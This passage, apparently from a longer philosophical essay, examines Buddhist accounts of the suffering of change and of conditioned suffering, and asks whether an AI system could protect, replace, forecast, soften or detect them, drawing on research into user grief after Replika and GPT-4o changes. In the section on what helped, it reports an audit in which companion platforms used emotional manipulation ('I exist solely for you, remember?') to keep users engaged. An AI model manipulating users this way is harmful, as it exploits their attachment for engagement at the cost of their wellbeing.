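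Harris uses "suffering of change" more broadly than most commentators, who reserve it for the pain that comes when a pleasure ends. He does so because he thinks the term should cover every way in which a feeling's pleasantness makes it unsatisfactory, which includes all these drawbacks.

The *Life of the Buddha*, a poem by the second-century author Aśvaghoṣa, illustrates the object-related kind. The future Buddha's father fills a room with courtesans to keep his son from leaving home. The prince turns them down but says he would enjoy such things too if old age, disease and death didn't exist. On this view, the pleasure is fine while it lasts. Another discourse adds that people also suffer in pursuit of pleasure, putting up with heat, cold and insect bites to become rich and then quarreling over the money.

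King Bhaddiya gave up his throne to become a monk, and the other monks heard him repeating "what bliss" as he meditated. They assumed he was daydreaming about his old riches and took him to the Buddha. Bhaddiya explained that as a king he had lived in constant fear of losing his wealth, despite all his guards, and that his mind was only now at ease. Harris remarks that, as far as we can tell from the story, the king might have slept soundly if invincible magical golems had protected his wealth. If so, the problem was the outside threat of theft, and better security would have fixed it.

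No guard could help the leper in the *Māgandiya Sutta*, who scratches his sores and scorches them over a pit of burning charcoal. This gives him some satisfaction but makes the sores worse. Harris thinks the pleasure is so impoverished that it is already a kind of suffering, whatever happens to the sores. He thinks a reader who sees only pleasure now and infection later has missed the point. The Buddha makes a similar comparison with a starving dog that gnaws a bare bone smeared with blood.

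Aśvaghoṣa also has a passage of this kind, in which pleasures no more satisfy desire than wood satisfies a fire in the wind. Harris concludes that courtesans whose beauty never faded would be the worst torment for a man who craved them. This seems to contradict the prince, who would have stayed if the courtesans' beauty had been permanent.

Harris reconciles the two passages by tracing both to the same mismatch between people's desire for permanence and a world where nothing is permanent. The passages describe this mismatch at different scales. In everyday terms, beauty lasts for years, and people are disappointed when it fades. At the scale of momentary impressions, as with the apple, people crave in each moment a lasting thing that isn't there. The sensualist therefore feels a subtle dissatisfaction all along, which Harris thinks one might even call subtle pain, and then obvious pain at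 the end.

The example of the leper, like that of the boil, begins with an illness, so it illustrates the Buddhist belief that craving is a disease but doesn't prove it.

### Protecting, replacing, forecasting and softening

Suppose a woman loves her house, which stands on a cliff that the sea is eroding. A capable AI system could protect the house by designing and running sea defences, replace it with an exact copy inland, forecast the year the original will fall, or make the loss easier by helping her move out gradually and say goodbye.

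Protection addresses two drawbacks of possessions, that they are hard to guard and that they don't last. But it removes the woman's fear only if she trusts it, and Bhaddiya was still afraid even though he had guards. The prince's complaint about old age, disease and death also applies to the woman herself, so even if the system keeps the house intact, she may become too frail to climb the stairs.

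Replacement helps when people want a kind of thing and not a particular one. A new kettle makes up for a broken one. A copy of a lost house will do for an owner who wanted the rooms and the light, but not for one who wanted the place where her children grew up. Replacement also does nothing about craving. A system that supplied a new pleasure whenever the last one faded would ease the craving briefly but then make it worse, as hot charcoal does to the leper's sores.

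A forecast does not stop the house from falling. It can help her prepare, or it can give her ten years of dread she would otherwise have avoided. It is the only one of these measures that bears on the subject-related side, because craving depends on treating impermanent things as permanent, and a date for the collapse directly contradicts that. But nearly everyone already knows that houses fall down and people die. The prince learned the same facts as everyone else, but unlike them he stopped delighting in what would not last. Information from outside can prompt that change, but the person has to make it.

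A system that softens the ending acts later still, when the pleasure is already turning into grief. Grief is painful feeling, so comforting her then treats painful suffering, and the tests for that form apply.

The same division applies to detection. A system could measure the erosion of the cliff better than the owner can, and could warn her about a loss she had never considered. The leper's problem would be harder to detect, because he reports satisfaction. Verification is also delayed, as with any pleasure. The system can show that its defences held this winter, but it can't show how the owner would take the loss until it happens.

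### How far people adapt to gains and losses

How much this matters depends partly on adaptation, people's tendency to return to their usual level of happiness after a change. Protecting gains achieves little if people soon get used to them, and there is less distress to soften if people adapt quickly to losses.

The best-known study is *Lottery Winners and Accident Victims* (1978), by Brickman, Coates and Janoff-Bulman. They asked 22 major lottery winners, 29 people paralysed in accidents and a comparison group of 22 to rate their present happiness from 0 to 5. The winners averaged 4.00 and the comparison group 3.82, which is not a meaningful difference in samples this small. Winners took less pleasure than the comparison group in everyday things such as talking with a friend or eating breakfast (3.33 against 3.82). This seems to support the Buddhist view of craving.

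The accident victims averaged 2.96, well below the others, though popular accounts often say that they had adapted too. Each person answered only once, so the researchers couldn't tell how anyone had changed.

Later researchers followed the same people over time. In *Long-Term Disability Is Associated With Lasting Changes in Subjective Well-Being* (2007), Lucas used two national surveys to follow 679 people in Germany and 272 in Britain for years before and after they became disabled. Their life satisfaction or well-being dropped by 0.40 to 1.27 standard deviations, a moderate to large fall, and recovered little. Gains can last too, as Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini found in *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being* (2020). Swedes who won large prizes remained more satisfied with their lives over a decade later, though the effect on how happy they felt was smaller.

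People don't get used to everything, so an outside system that prevented a serious loss could make a difference for years. The Swedish result counts more strongly against the subject-related critique, though it doesn't refute it. Satisfaction with life is a judgement, and a winner can judge that life is going well while still wanting the next thing, just as Harris's sensualist believes that he is enjoying himself thoroughly.

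### AI companions that changed or disappeared

AI products have caused the suffering of change by giving people something to love and then altering it. The clearest early case is Replika, an app that offers an AI friend or partner. On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company then removed erotic role play for users everywhere. Roughly half of Replika's users were in romantic relationships with their companions. Companions that had flirted back now answered, "let's change the subject".

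For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Replika communities on Reddit in January and February 2023. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the change to 141 a day after it, while positive posts rose from 24 to 60. People post more when they are upset, so the share of negative posts is a fairer measure. It rose by 11 percentage points, but fell by one over the same dates in 2022. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total.

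Software did most of this sorting, and the results were fairly rough. The researchers read 100 of the posts it labelled sad and found that 65 expressed sadness explicitly and 40 linked sadness to the complete loss of the companion. The negative mood lasted almost to the end of February, when the data stop. In late March the company let users who had joined before February restore their old companions.

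A survey of 120 Replika users by the same team helps show whether this was mourning or annoyance at a worse product. The team asked them to imagine that various things they used or loved had ceased to exist. On a 100-point scale, the users rated their expected mourning at 64 for their Replika, 75 for a pet and 47 for a favourite brand. They did not expect to be more disappointed by losing Replika than by losing a favourite app or car, so the difference was specific to mourning. However, these were predictions from users recruited through Replika's official channels, who are probably more devoted than most.

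Before the update, positive and negative posts were about equally common, so a system that monitored only the pain people felt would have had no warning. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that the distress afterwards was concentrated among people who described the update as losing an attachment figure, someone they relied on for comfort and security. This suggests that a system should ask people what a companion means to them as well as how they feel. But the finding describes people's distress after the event, so it doesn't show how well their answers in January would have predicted their grief in February.

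GPT-4o was a general assistant in ChatGPT that some users came to treat as a friend. OpenAI removed it on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it within days after protests. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) samples the first reactions, including that of a Japanese user who compared the old model to a friend of the heart and "cried all morning". Its examples were selected for clarity, so they don't show how common such reactions were.

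*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag #keep4o between 6 and 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks. One user, whose companion was called Rui, wrote that without 4o "he's not Rui". The posts came from only 381 accounts, and people who write under a protest hashtag are performing for an audience to some extent, so the 27% is weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general.

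Lai's analysis also helps separate grief from anger at having no choice. Posts that explicitly complained about losing the choice of model were about twice as likely as others to argue in terms of rights. They were only 1.12 times as likely to use language of grief and attachment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A company could therefore calm some of the anger by consulting its users and still leave the people who had lost Rui as unhappy as before.

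The protests continued into 2026. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) collected 61,846 posts by 6,270 accounts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, to classify them. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% cited trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship, and 28% cited the lack of an equivalent.

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) is the widest comparison, covering 30 changes or closures on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026. Expressions of anxiety, stress, suicidal thoughts and grief in the platforms' Reddit communities rose immediately when a disruption began. Most consistently, reactions were worse when the change removed the features that had sustained the relationship. But the researchers included most kinds of change only if news coverage or other records showed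 that users had reacted badly, so the results can't show how often a change does harm.

### What helped, and what it left alone

The same research gives some evidence on each of the four measures. For protection, De Freitas and colleagues asked 320 users of AI companions to imagine an update. When the update made the companion cold, mourning averaged 51 out of 100, or 39 if users could go back to the old version, so the option helped but mourning remained high. When the update changed nothing, mourning averaged 8, but rose to 16 if the researchers mentioned that users could go back. The researchers suspect that the offer made people wonder what had changed. Bhaddiya's guards may have had a similar effect on him, by reminding him every night that he had something to steal.

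Replacing a companion with a better one can also hurt users. In another experiment, 302 users imagined their companion either unchanged or improved in one of two ways. Mourning averaged 14 with no change, 21 if the companion became better at understanding language, and 40 if it could talk with thousands of other people and be in love with hundreds of them. Users agreed that this last companion was technically more capable, but that did not make up for the fact that they would no longer be special to it.

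Advance warning is harder to judge. OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice before it retired GPT-4o for good in February, and Wu found that posting peaked around the retirement date, at a higher level than in August, when OpenAI removed the model as it launched GPT-5. This doesn't show that the notice was useless, since only the February retirement was permanent. Do and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which a warning before the end of an immersive AI interaction reduced feelings of loss, particularly among the most attached people.

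*"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of five online communities for users of AI companions, found no major platform with a deliberately designed ending. It proposes that companies give users explicit closure, so they don't wonder whether the companion might return, and steer them towards relationships with other people. The comparison of 30 disruptions supports the general idea, because reactions on several measures were worse where companies gave users little help with the transition.

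All of this concerns the object of craving, and whether the companion stays the same, comes back, or ends with a proper goodbye. None of these studies measured whether anyone craved less. Some products encourage craving. De Freitas describes an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which used emotional manipulation when a user tried to leave, with lines such as "I exist solely for you, remember?" These tactics kept people talking for longer. A company that earns money from engagement has reason both to protect the companion and to strengthen users' craving for it, so users could have a perfectly reliable product and still be worse off in the way the leper is.

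### The dispute over whether pleasure exists

Buddhists have long disagreed about whether there is any pleasure to protect. *Points of Controversy*, a translated record of early debates, includes an exchange with the Gokulikas, a school that regarded all conditioned things as nothing but hot embers. Their opponent lists worldly and spiritual pleasures, including those of the senses, renunciation and solitude. The Gokulikas answer by quoting the Buddha's sermon that "All is on fire".

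The quotation gives them little support. In it, the Buddha lists pleasure, pain and neutral feeling separately and says that all three are burning. The fires he names include passion, hate and ignorance, so a pleasure can burn in this sense and still be pleasant.

Vasubandhu's commentary gives the arguments more fully. *Abhidharmakośabhāṣya (Treasury of Metaphysics with Self-Commentary)* (Hanner, 2021) explains that the commentary records the main disputes among the early schools. Those who deny pleasure point out that food, drink and warmth start to hurt when a person has too much. They argue that a real cause of pleasure would not turn into a cause of pain just because there was more of it. They also hold that people feel pleasure only when something eases hunger, cold or tiredness, or replaces one pain with another. For example, a porter who shifts a load to the other shoulder feels better,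 although the load weighs the same.

The reply in the commentary is that objects never cause feelings on their own. A fire is pleasant to someone who is cold and unpleasant to someone who is hot, so the fire together with a certain state of the body reliably causes the pleasure. People also enjoy a fragrance without first having suffered from its absence, which seems decisive against the claim that *all* pleasure is relief. The deniers would have to suppose that everyone who enjoys the smell of jasmine had an unnoticed pain beforehand.

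A weaker version of the relief view survives this. According to the Tibetan teaching in a lecture from BW Monastery, present pleasures "mostly arise only upon the relief of suffering". "Mostly" leaves room for the jasmine, although according to the rest of that sentence, pleasure does not exist naturally, apart from the removal of suffering.

Śāntideva, an eighth-century Indian monk, argues that neither pain nor pleasure is ultimately real, meaning that neither exists by its own nature whatever the conditions. This is easy to confuse with the relief view. Tsadra's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 9.88* sets out his argument with several Tibetan commentaries. If pain were ultimately real, joy could never displace it. If pleasure were, good food would delight someone whose child had just died. Both consequences are false. Harris thinks it natural to see the subject-related critique as the ancestor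 of such denials, but Śāntideva's argument counts against pain exactly as much as against pleasure.

Śāntideva then considers the objection that a faint pain might persist beneath a strong pleasure. Tsadra's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 9.90* includes a reply by the Tibetan scholar Mipham (1846–1912). His imagined opponent compares the pain to a drop of brine in a large quantity of treacle. Mipham answers that if the pleasure is strong enough to remove the obvious pain, it should remove the faint pain too. The opponent then claims that the pain is still there but the person experiences it as mild pleasure. Mipham replies that it is therefore mild pleasure, and asks what purpose it serves to call it pain.

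This is a problem for Harris's suggestion that a subtle pain runs through the sensualist's enjoyment. If Mipham is right, a system that scanned a contented person's brain for traces of pain would find none. The subject-related drawback might still be real, but it would have to consist in the craving and the mistake behind it rather than in a faint unpleasant feeling.

Commenting on the next verse, Mipham concludes that pleasure and pain arise from a person's thoughts and are not in the objects. His examples are that melted butter appeals to a hungry person and disgusts someone with nausea, and that a dung heap repels a fastidious person but not a pig (Tsadra's *Bodhicaryāvatāra · Verse 9.91*). The butter example doesn't quite show that thoughts are the source, because hunger and nausea are conditions of the body. It fits Vasubandhu's account just as well, and a doctor can treat nausea without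 changing the patient's thoughts.

If those who deny pleasure are right, every pleasure is a reduction in pain, and when a pleasure ends, the pain comes back. The suffering of change would then be a kind of painful suffering, and a system that aims to reduce felt pain would in principle cover it. But this pain would be much harder to detect than a toothache, because the system would have to find it in people who sincerely report that they are enjoying themselves. Protecting a pleasure would still be worthwhile because it would keep the pain from returning.

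AI companions fit this picture better than jasmine does. In experiments that De Freitas summarises, talking to one relieved loneliness about as much as talking to a human stranger. The relief came back each day for a week but did not build up. If relief is all that users get, losing the companion should return them to the loneliness they started with. The grief over Replika and GPT-4o seems to go beyond that. But the studies compare users' posts after the loss with posts from just before it. They don't measure how lonely users were before they had a companion, so they can't show whether users lost a pleasure or only relief from loneliness.

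If Śāntideva is right that no object is pleasant in itself, a system that guarantees someone an object still can't guarantee that they will enjoy it, as the example of the grieving parent with a plate of good food shows. If Vasubandhu is right, a system that kept the house on the cliff standing for another ten years would have given its owner something worth having for that time, even if she still craved permanence and the loss still hurt when it came.

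## Conditioned suffering and the disagreement over what it is

Most feelings in an ordinary day are neither pleasant nor painful. A woman reading at her desk feels the chair, her sleeves and the air in the room, and minds none of them. She has no pain to relieve or pleasure to lose, but the commentators still count these feelings as conditioned dukkha. Harris finds this somewhat puzzling, since it isn't obvious why a neutral feeling should be suffering at all.

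Buddhist authors and modern scholars have given at least four explanations of conditioned suffering. These differ on whether the woman feels it, whether awakening would rid her of it, and whether anyone else could detect it in her.

### "Whatever is felt"

In SN 36.11, a monk on retreat notices an apparent contradiction in the Buddha's teaching. The Buddha has taught that there are three feelings: pleasant, painful and neutral. He has also taught that "whatever is felt is included in suffering" (Dhamma.gift, *Saṁyutta Nikāya*). The monk asks the Buddha what he meant by the second statement.

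The Buddha praises the question and answers that he was referring to the impermanence of conditioned things, which are "liable to destruction, to evanescence, to fading away, to cessation and to change" in the translation on Access to Insight. He keeps the three feelings distinct and doesn't tell the monk that neutral feelings are painful. In *Anicca Suttaṁ*, a nearby discourse translated by Bodhi (2000), he describes all three as impermanent and conditioned. In a verse from the same chapter, in *Linked Discourses on Feelings*, a disciple knows all three feelings, including neutral feeling, as suffering and as "deceptive, falling apart".

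The Buddha doesn't explain here why a feeling that will pass is therefore suffering. The argument needs another premise, because impermanence can be good, as it is with a toothache. The four explanations are easiest to understand as attempts to supply that premise.

The rest of SN 36.11 offers an ambiguous hint. The Buddha describes how conditioned things stop one by one as meditation deepens. Speech stops first, then deliberate thought, then joy, then breathing. In the last state, perception and feeling stop as well, so the meditator feels nothing that could be "included in suffering", which suggests that the trouble lies in feeling itself. But the Buddha then describes a monk free of taints, meaning an awakened one, in whom greed, hatred and delusion have stopped. This monk still has feelings whenever he isn't in that last state, which suggests that the trouble lies in greed, hatred and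 delusion instead.

### Painful or eventually disappointing

Part of the puzzle may come from the word *dukkha*. Vetter (1998), in *Explanations of dukkha*, argues that the first sermon uses it in two slightly different senses. Birth, illness and the other events on the list are dukkha because they cause pain. The five aggregates, which come last, are dukkha in the sense of "eventually disappointing" or "unsatisfactory", because they are impermanent. The aggregates don't always cause pain, and on Vetter's reading nobody in the early texts claimed that they did.

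Much of the evidence concerns the Pali particle *pi*, "also", which appears with most items on the list (birth also is dukkha, ageing also is dukkha). In Hermann Oldenberg's 1879 edition of the monastic code, it appears with the aggregates too, which makes them one more example. Other editors leave it out there. V. Trenckner did so in 1888 because he trusted the older readings in Buddhaghosa's commentary, although every Burmese manuscript he knew of had it. Without *pi*, the line looks like a summary in which all these sufferings come down, "in brief", to the aggregates. Buddhaghosa read it that way and explained that actual pain never occurs without the aggregates.

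Vetter checked about 300 other uses of *saṅkhittena*, the word for "in brief". In these, it introduces something that still needs explaining, with at most one doubtful exception where it sums up what came before. Vetter also found many passages that trace the dukkha of the aggregates to their impermanence, and none that explains it as Buddhaghosa does. Vetter concludes that the line is another example, in a shifted sense, and probably a later addition to the list.

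The argument that the line is not a summary seems strong. The argument that it was added later is weaker, because a teacher can use one word in two senses in the same talk. But the point about meaning holds no matter who composed the line. If Vetter is right, a result of no pain when a system assesses the woman at her desk would not contradict anything in the first sermon.

In a closing note, Vetter links the problem to SN 36.11 and refers readers to Schmithausen (1977), *Zur buddhistischen Lehre von der dreifachen Leidhaftigkeit*, a lecture on the three forms of dukkha. The title uses the abstract noun *Leidhaftigkeit*, roughly "the quality of involving suffering". Oldenberg had translated the line about the aggregates with the plain noun *Leiden*, "suffering". Vetter objects that the Pali word is an adjective and that nobody can call pleasant or neutral feeling *Leiden*. Similarly, in English,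 it is much easier to believe that a neutral feeling is unsatisfactory than that it is suffering.

Vetter's translation, "eventually disappointing," can describe even neutral feelings, because people may miss them once they are gone. Few people take any pleasure in breathing through both nostrils, for example, until a cold blocks one of them. The translation also makes the claim about the aggregates more modest. But a thing can disappoint only someone who was counting on it, so the translation doesn't explain what is wrong with a neutral feeling that comes and goes without anyone caring.

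### Rise and fall

According to Buddhaghosa, rise and fall are themselves a kind of oppression, the constant pressure described in *Scriptural Definitions*. That work adds another Pali definition, under which a conditioned thing is "subject to danger" because it offers no safety to anyone attached to it.

The same work tries to connect this pressure with pain. On its account, people feel pain when the pressure reaches a certain level relative to their body and mind. It compares this with temperature, since someone who feels pleasantly cool is still feeling some heat. A neutral feeling would then be pressure too low to hurt, different from pain only in degree.

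This makes conditioned suffering easier to picture, but it doesn't fit SN 36.11 well. Painful and neutral feelings are equally impermanent, so impermanence can't explain why one hurts and the other doesn't. Pain doesn't seem to depend on the rate of change either, since fast music changes far more from second to second than a dull toothache does.

Vasubandhu took the idea of rise and fall to its limit, holding that every conditioned thing perishes as soon as it has come into being and that nothing outside it makes it perish. *Abhidharmakosha*, a compilation of translations with extracts from his commentary, gives several of his arguments. He argues that destruction has no cause, because whatever depends on a cause is something made, and destruction is only an absence, which nobody can make. He also argues that a thing that did not perish at once would be the same thing a moment later, with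 no more reason to perish then. It could not change first and perish afterwards, he says, because once it had changed it would no longer be the same thing.

The obvious objection is that people can see fire destroy kindling. Vasubandhu answers that they see only the kindling and then its absence. The fire could have destroyed the kindling, or the kindling could have been perishing and being replaced all along until the fire stopped the replacement. He compares the second possibility to laying a hand on a ringing bell. The sound was already dying away at every moment, and the hand only prevents more from arising.

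If Vasubandhu is right, no drug or machine can make a feeling last. It can only influence what comes next, by replacing the feeling with another or by stopping feelings altogether. His argument about absences is not very convincing, since darkness is also an absence and someone who switches off a lamp appears to cause it. He would presumably reply that the switch only stops the light from renewing itself. But the argument matters little in practice. In a 2008 course of teachings on Tsongkhapa's book, the Dalai Lama said that one early school, the Vaibhāṣikas, described impermanence as a sequence in which a thing arises, lasts for a while, decays and ceases. Every feeling ends on that view too, only more slowly.

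### Seeds of later pain

A second explanation is that a neutral moment is suffering because of the dormant tendencies, or "seeds", that accompany it. Tsongkhapa's boil stands for these tendencies. Asaṅga calls them "a state of indisposition" (*dauṣṭhulya*) that accompanies conditioned suffering, and adds that in this condition "one's welfare is not secure". In a passage Harris quotes, Tsongkhapa writes that even without painful feeling, countless sufferings are "just on the verge of arising".

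This explanation supplies the premise that SN 36.11 leaves out. The Dalai Lama begins with Dharmakīrti, an Indian Buddhist logician who held that people should recognise their existence as suffering because it is impermanent. Anything that changes from moment to moment, he argues, depends on causes and is under their power. For human existence, the causes are karma and afflictions, and the first of them is ignorance. Ignorance is inauspicious, so its result must be too, and nobody has grounds to be satisfied with the life it produces.

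On this version, a feeling is suffering because its causes are bad, and its impermanence only shows that it depends on causes. This avoids the problem that the end of a toothache is welcome, because the feeling that follows comes from the same bad causes. The weak step is the claim that a bad cause must have a bad result. Earlier in the same session, the Dalai Lama says that an effect's particular qualities depend on those of its causes. This is reasonable, but an effect can depend on its cause without being like it, as when roses grow well in manure.

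The Dalai Lama also tells a story about a learned Mongolian in Tibet who had fallen into disgrace and felt sorry for himself. The scholar touched his body and remarked that he could suffer all this misery only because he had a body. Tsongkhapa similarly calls the aggregates "vessels" for suffering in future lives, for illness and old age in this one, and for the pains and failed pleasures that come with them.

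To show how widespread conditioned suffering is, Tsongkhapa quotes a sutra in which the Buddha tells his brother Nanda that walking may seem pleasant, but a person who walked all day without sitting or lying down would feel only intense pain. The same applies to sitting, standing and lying down, so the woman at her desk, though comfortable now, would be in pain if she never got up.

The example is persuasive about bodies but proves less about craving, because an awakened person's legs would also ache after a day's walk. The "seeds" in this explanation therefore include two different things, the body's susceptibility to pain, which remains in an awakened person, and the mind's tendency to crave and get angry, which does not.

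### Being made of parts

The word *saṅkhāra* can also suggest something put together. Ruzsa (2003), in *The Types of Suffering in the Mahāvyutpatti and the Pāli Canon*, argues that conditioned suffering probably originally meant "the suffering inherent in anything of a composite nature". The *Mahāvyutpatti* is an old Sanskrit and Tibetan glossary that lists the three forms of dukkha.

Ruzsa argues against an alternative reading of *saṅkhāra* as subliminal impressions, the traces that past experience leaves in the mind. The comparison covers groups of three from outside Buddhism, including one in the *Yoga Sūtra*, a classic text of Hindu philosophy. Asaṅga's seeds are a lot like subliminal impressions. If Ruzsa is right, the explanation Asaṅga and Tsongkhapa favour is probably a later development, though it may still be the better one.

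Ruzsa also suggests that the three forms of dukkha are connected to the three marks of existence (suffering, impermanence and non-self). If the two lists match item by item, pain would go with suffering and change with impermanence, which leaves formations for non-self. That makes some sense, because a person who consists of five processes has no single owner in charge of them, and whatever has been put together can fall apart.

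*Scriptural Definitions* gives some support to treating this as a separate idea. It reports that the *Paṭisambhidāmagga*, an early Pali work of analysis, lists "constructed" as one of four senses in which the first noble truth is dukkha, separate from "oppressed", "burning" and "subject to change". But the accompanying explanation is that a constructed thing depends on other factors and is therefore inconstant, which again relies on rise and fall. The two explanations give different reasons why a thing is unsatisfactory, but they apply to nearly all the same things.

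Being composite, like being impermanent, does not make something dukkha without a further premise. Nobody thinks a bicycle is defective just because it has parts. Having parts becomes a defect for a rider who expected the bicycle to need no maintenance.

### Insecurity and anxiety

Harris's explanation comes closest to everyday experience. It starts from Āryadeva, a philosopher of about 300 CE, who wrote that nobody can find the first cause of even a single effect, and that anyone who sees how vast the causes are should be frightened. Harris finds two reasons for this fear. First, a person's present state depends on a huge network of causes that nobody controls, so suffering could replace it at any moment. Second, whatever happens now will help to cause countless later sufferings. Harris compares the first problem to working for a company that keeps threatening to fire its staff, which is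 unsatisfactory even in the weeks when it fires nobody.

Harris thinks the emotion that goes with conditioned suffering can't be fear of anything in particular, such as an operation or a divorce, because conditioned suffering applies even to things people are indifferent to. The emotion is closer to anxiety in the philosopher Martin Heidegger's sense, a background unease about existing under these conditions at all.

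Harris then imagines trying to persuade a friend to leave an abusive partner. The friend replies that the good times and the quiet times outweigh the violence. One answer is that worry about the next attack spoils the good times. Harris thinks Buddhists make the same argument about ordinary life as a whole.

In this comparison, the friend has memories of violence and good reason to expect more, but the woman at her desk may have nothing like that on her mind. Āryadeva's fear comes to people who have thought about how vast the causes are. Harris also cites the translator Artemus Engle, who writes that reflecting on constant change "creates a profound sense of helplessness". In both cases, the unease follows the reflection. But Harris writes elsewhere that anxiety contaminates *all* the experience of people who have not awakened, and that would have to include people who have never thought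 about any of this.

These are different claims. If the anxiety comes only with reflection, conditioned suffering was there beforehand, and the anxiety is a reaction to noticing it. If everyone has the anxiety all the time, many people must be anxious without knowing it, and Mipham's objection to faint pains beneath strong pleasures applies here too. The definitions pose a further problem, because anxiety that hurts is painful feeling. A moment full of it would not be neutral, and the commentators would class it as painful suffering.

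Harris presents this anxiety as only one part of conditioned suffering. His summary begins with instability and the way each moment helps to cause later suffering, and the anxiety results from these. On this reading, his account includes much of what Buddhaghosa and Asaṅga say and adds an emotion.

### The eyelash

Vasubandhu's commentary uses a simile to explain who feels conditioned suffering. In Pruden's translation, an eyelash goes unnoticed on the palm of the hand but causes pain in the eye. Ordinary people are like the palm and don't notice conditioned suffering. The noble ones, who have seen the four truths for themselves, are like the eye, and conditioned suffering distresses them greatly.

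Unlike the boil, an eyelash on the palm doesn't suggest a faint soreness. It is an ordinary object lying where it does no harm. Vasubandhu can therefore say that conditioned suffering is present in the woman at her desk without claiming that she is in unnoticed pain, so Mipham's objection doesn't apply.

It is less clear whether the noble ones come to feel something that hurts or to understand something that makes their old life unacceptable. A passage in the *Yogācārabhūmi*, a large treatise from Asaṅga's school, supports the second reading. Ordinary beings think "self" and "mine" about their own bodies and become proud, while the noble ones "observe only suffering". The passage describes two ways of seeing the same thing and doesn't mention a new sensation.

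If the distress is a real pain, a student who makes progress will hurt more for a time, and a program that tracks distress every evening will record the progress as a setback. If it is an understanding, the program may record nothing. In both cases, the program's earlier readings would have been accurate, because the student did feel fine.

The simile therefore seems to count against Harris's stronger claim, that anxiety contaminates every ordinary moment, but it fits the weaker claim well. People can have conditioned suffering without feeling it, and they may begin to feel it once they recognise it.

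### Whether awakened people still have it

An awakened person still has a body and feelings until death. Whether conditioned suffering continues until then depends on what it is.

If conditioned suffering consists in rise and fall, an awakened person has as much of it as anyone else, because their feelings pass just as quickly. The same is true if it consists in being composite, since awakened people are still made up of the five aggregates. The Pali formula that all conditioned things are dukkha also applies to them.

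*Scriptural Definitions* softens this with the distinction that Buddhaghosa applied to the mental states of the path. Unlike the formula, the first noble truth covers only what causes problems for human beings, namely the aggregates as objects of clinging, and it presents them more as a basis for suffering than as being under pressure. An awakened person no longer clings, and so would seem to have the dukkha of the formula without that of the noble truth. But the same work also describes the dukkha of the noble truth as a result of past action, defilement and craving. An awakened person's body is one of those results, so the distinction resolves the question better for the mind than for the body.

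Harris answers no, because he thinks conditioned suffering arises only where there is ignorance and craving. This seems right if conditioned suffering is a background anxiety, because someone free of craving has no reason to be uneasy. His answer is harder to reconcile with his opening definition, the unsatisfactoriness that things have because they depend on causes, since an awakened person's enjoyment of an apple also depends on causes. Harris can avoid the contradiction only by relying on his later summary, in which a moment counts as conditioned suffering because it occurs in a mind influenced by ignorance and craving.

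In Asaṅga's and Tsongkhapa's explanation, an awakened person no longer has the seeds of anger and craving, so a neutral moment can't grow into resentment. The body can still hurt, as the Buddha's splinter shows. Readers may therefore disagree about whether conditioned suffering has ended. Those who think the mental seeds are the important part will say it has, while those who give more weight to the sutra on walking will say that part of it remains.

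Vasubandhu allows the mixed answer by limiting suffering to impure things, as he also does in an earlier pair of verses, available on Wisdom Library, about the aggregates. Tibetan Buddhists make a similar restriction in the four seals, a short statement of the main Buddhist doctrines, which the Dalai Lama explains in the same teachings. According to the seals, all conditioned things are impermanent, but only contaminated things, those connected with karma and afflictions, are suffering.

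Mahāyāna Buddhists have a strong reason to want this restriction. The Dalai Lama describes a dispute about what happens when a Buddha dies. Some hold that the person ceases completely, like the flame of a butter lamp. Nāgārjuna, the founder of the Madhyamaka school, objected that nobody could then attain final nirvana, since the person would no longer exist when it occurred. The Dalai Lama himself says that Buddhas and their minds continue for as long as there are beings to help. If such a mind changes from moment to moment, and if change were enough to make something suffering, Buddhahood would be endless conditioned suffering. Buddhists who think a Buddha's mind stops at death can accept the broader definition more easily, because on their view the suffering would end.

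### What a detector could find

If conditioned suffering is rise and fall, or being composite, then everyone who has any feeling at all has it, and a detector could correctly report "present" without measuring anything. The result would be the same for the woman at her desk, a man with a broken leg and a Buddha. Because it would never vary, it couldn't show whether anything had helped, and a system with this target could not improve its score without stopping someone's experience. Deep anaesthesia would reduce the number of feelings, but they would resume when the patient woke up.

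The dormant tendencies that Asaṅga and Tsongkhapa describe could in principle show in how people react when provoked. Two people who are equally calm in a waiting room may react differently when somebody pushes in front of them. An allergist finds an allergy in a patient without symptoms by putting a little pollen on the skin and waiting for a reaction. An AI system that had interacted with someone for years could do much the same without setting up tests, by noting how easily a slight makes the person angry and how long the anger lasts.

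Asaṅga defines an affliction as something that disturbs the mind when it arises, which gives a detector something to look for. The Dalai Lama points out that strong compassion also disturbs the mind, because a compassionate person shares in someone else's pain. He suggests adding that an affliction disturbs people without any control on their part, whereas they choose and cultivate compassion. A detector that responded only to disturbance would report an affliction in a nurse who was upset by a patient's death. Avoiding that error would require information about whether the nurse had chosen to be open to that grief, which would probably have to come from the nurse.

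Such a test is also much better at finding tendencies than at ruling them out. Someone who stays calm when a stranger jumps the queue may still be furious about an inheritance, and no system could try every provocation. Karma from earlier lives is even harder to test for, because Tsongkhapa doesn't describe any present sign of it apart from having a body and mind of this kind. A system could report, with some confidence, that a person was less quick to anger than last year, but it could not report that the seeds were gone.

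Background anxiety would be the easiest target. A system could ask about it or watch for restlessness and poor sleep, much as existing programs do for other kinds of anxiety. It would miss contented people who have never thought about the matter, and it would have trouble telling unease about existence from worry about money. Treating the unease would also conflict with Tsongkhapa's advice to meditate on conditioned suffering often, so as to become disenchanted with it. He warns that without such reflection nobody will really want to be free. A system that calmed this unease each time it appeared would improve people's anxiety scores but weaken their motive to seek freedom.

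## Whether anyone else can end a person's conditioned suffering

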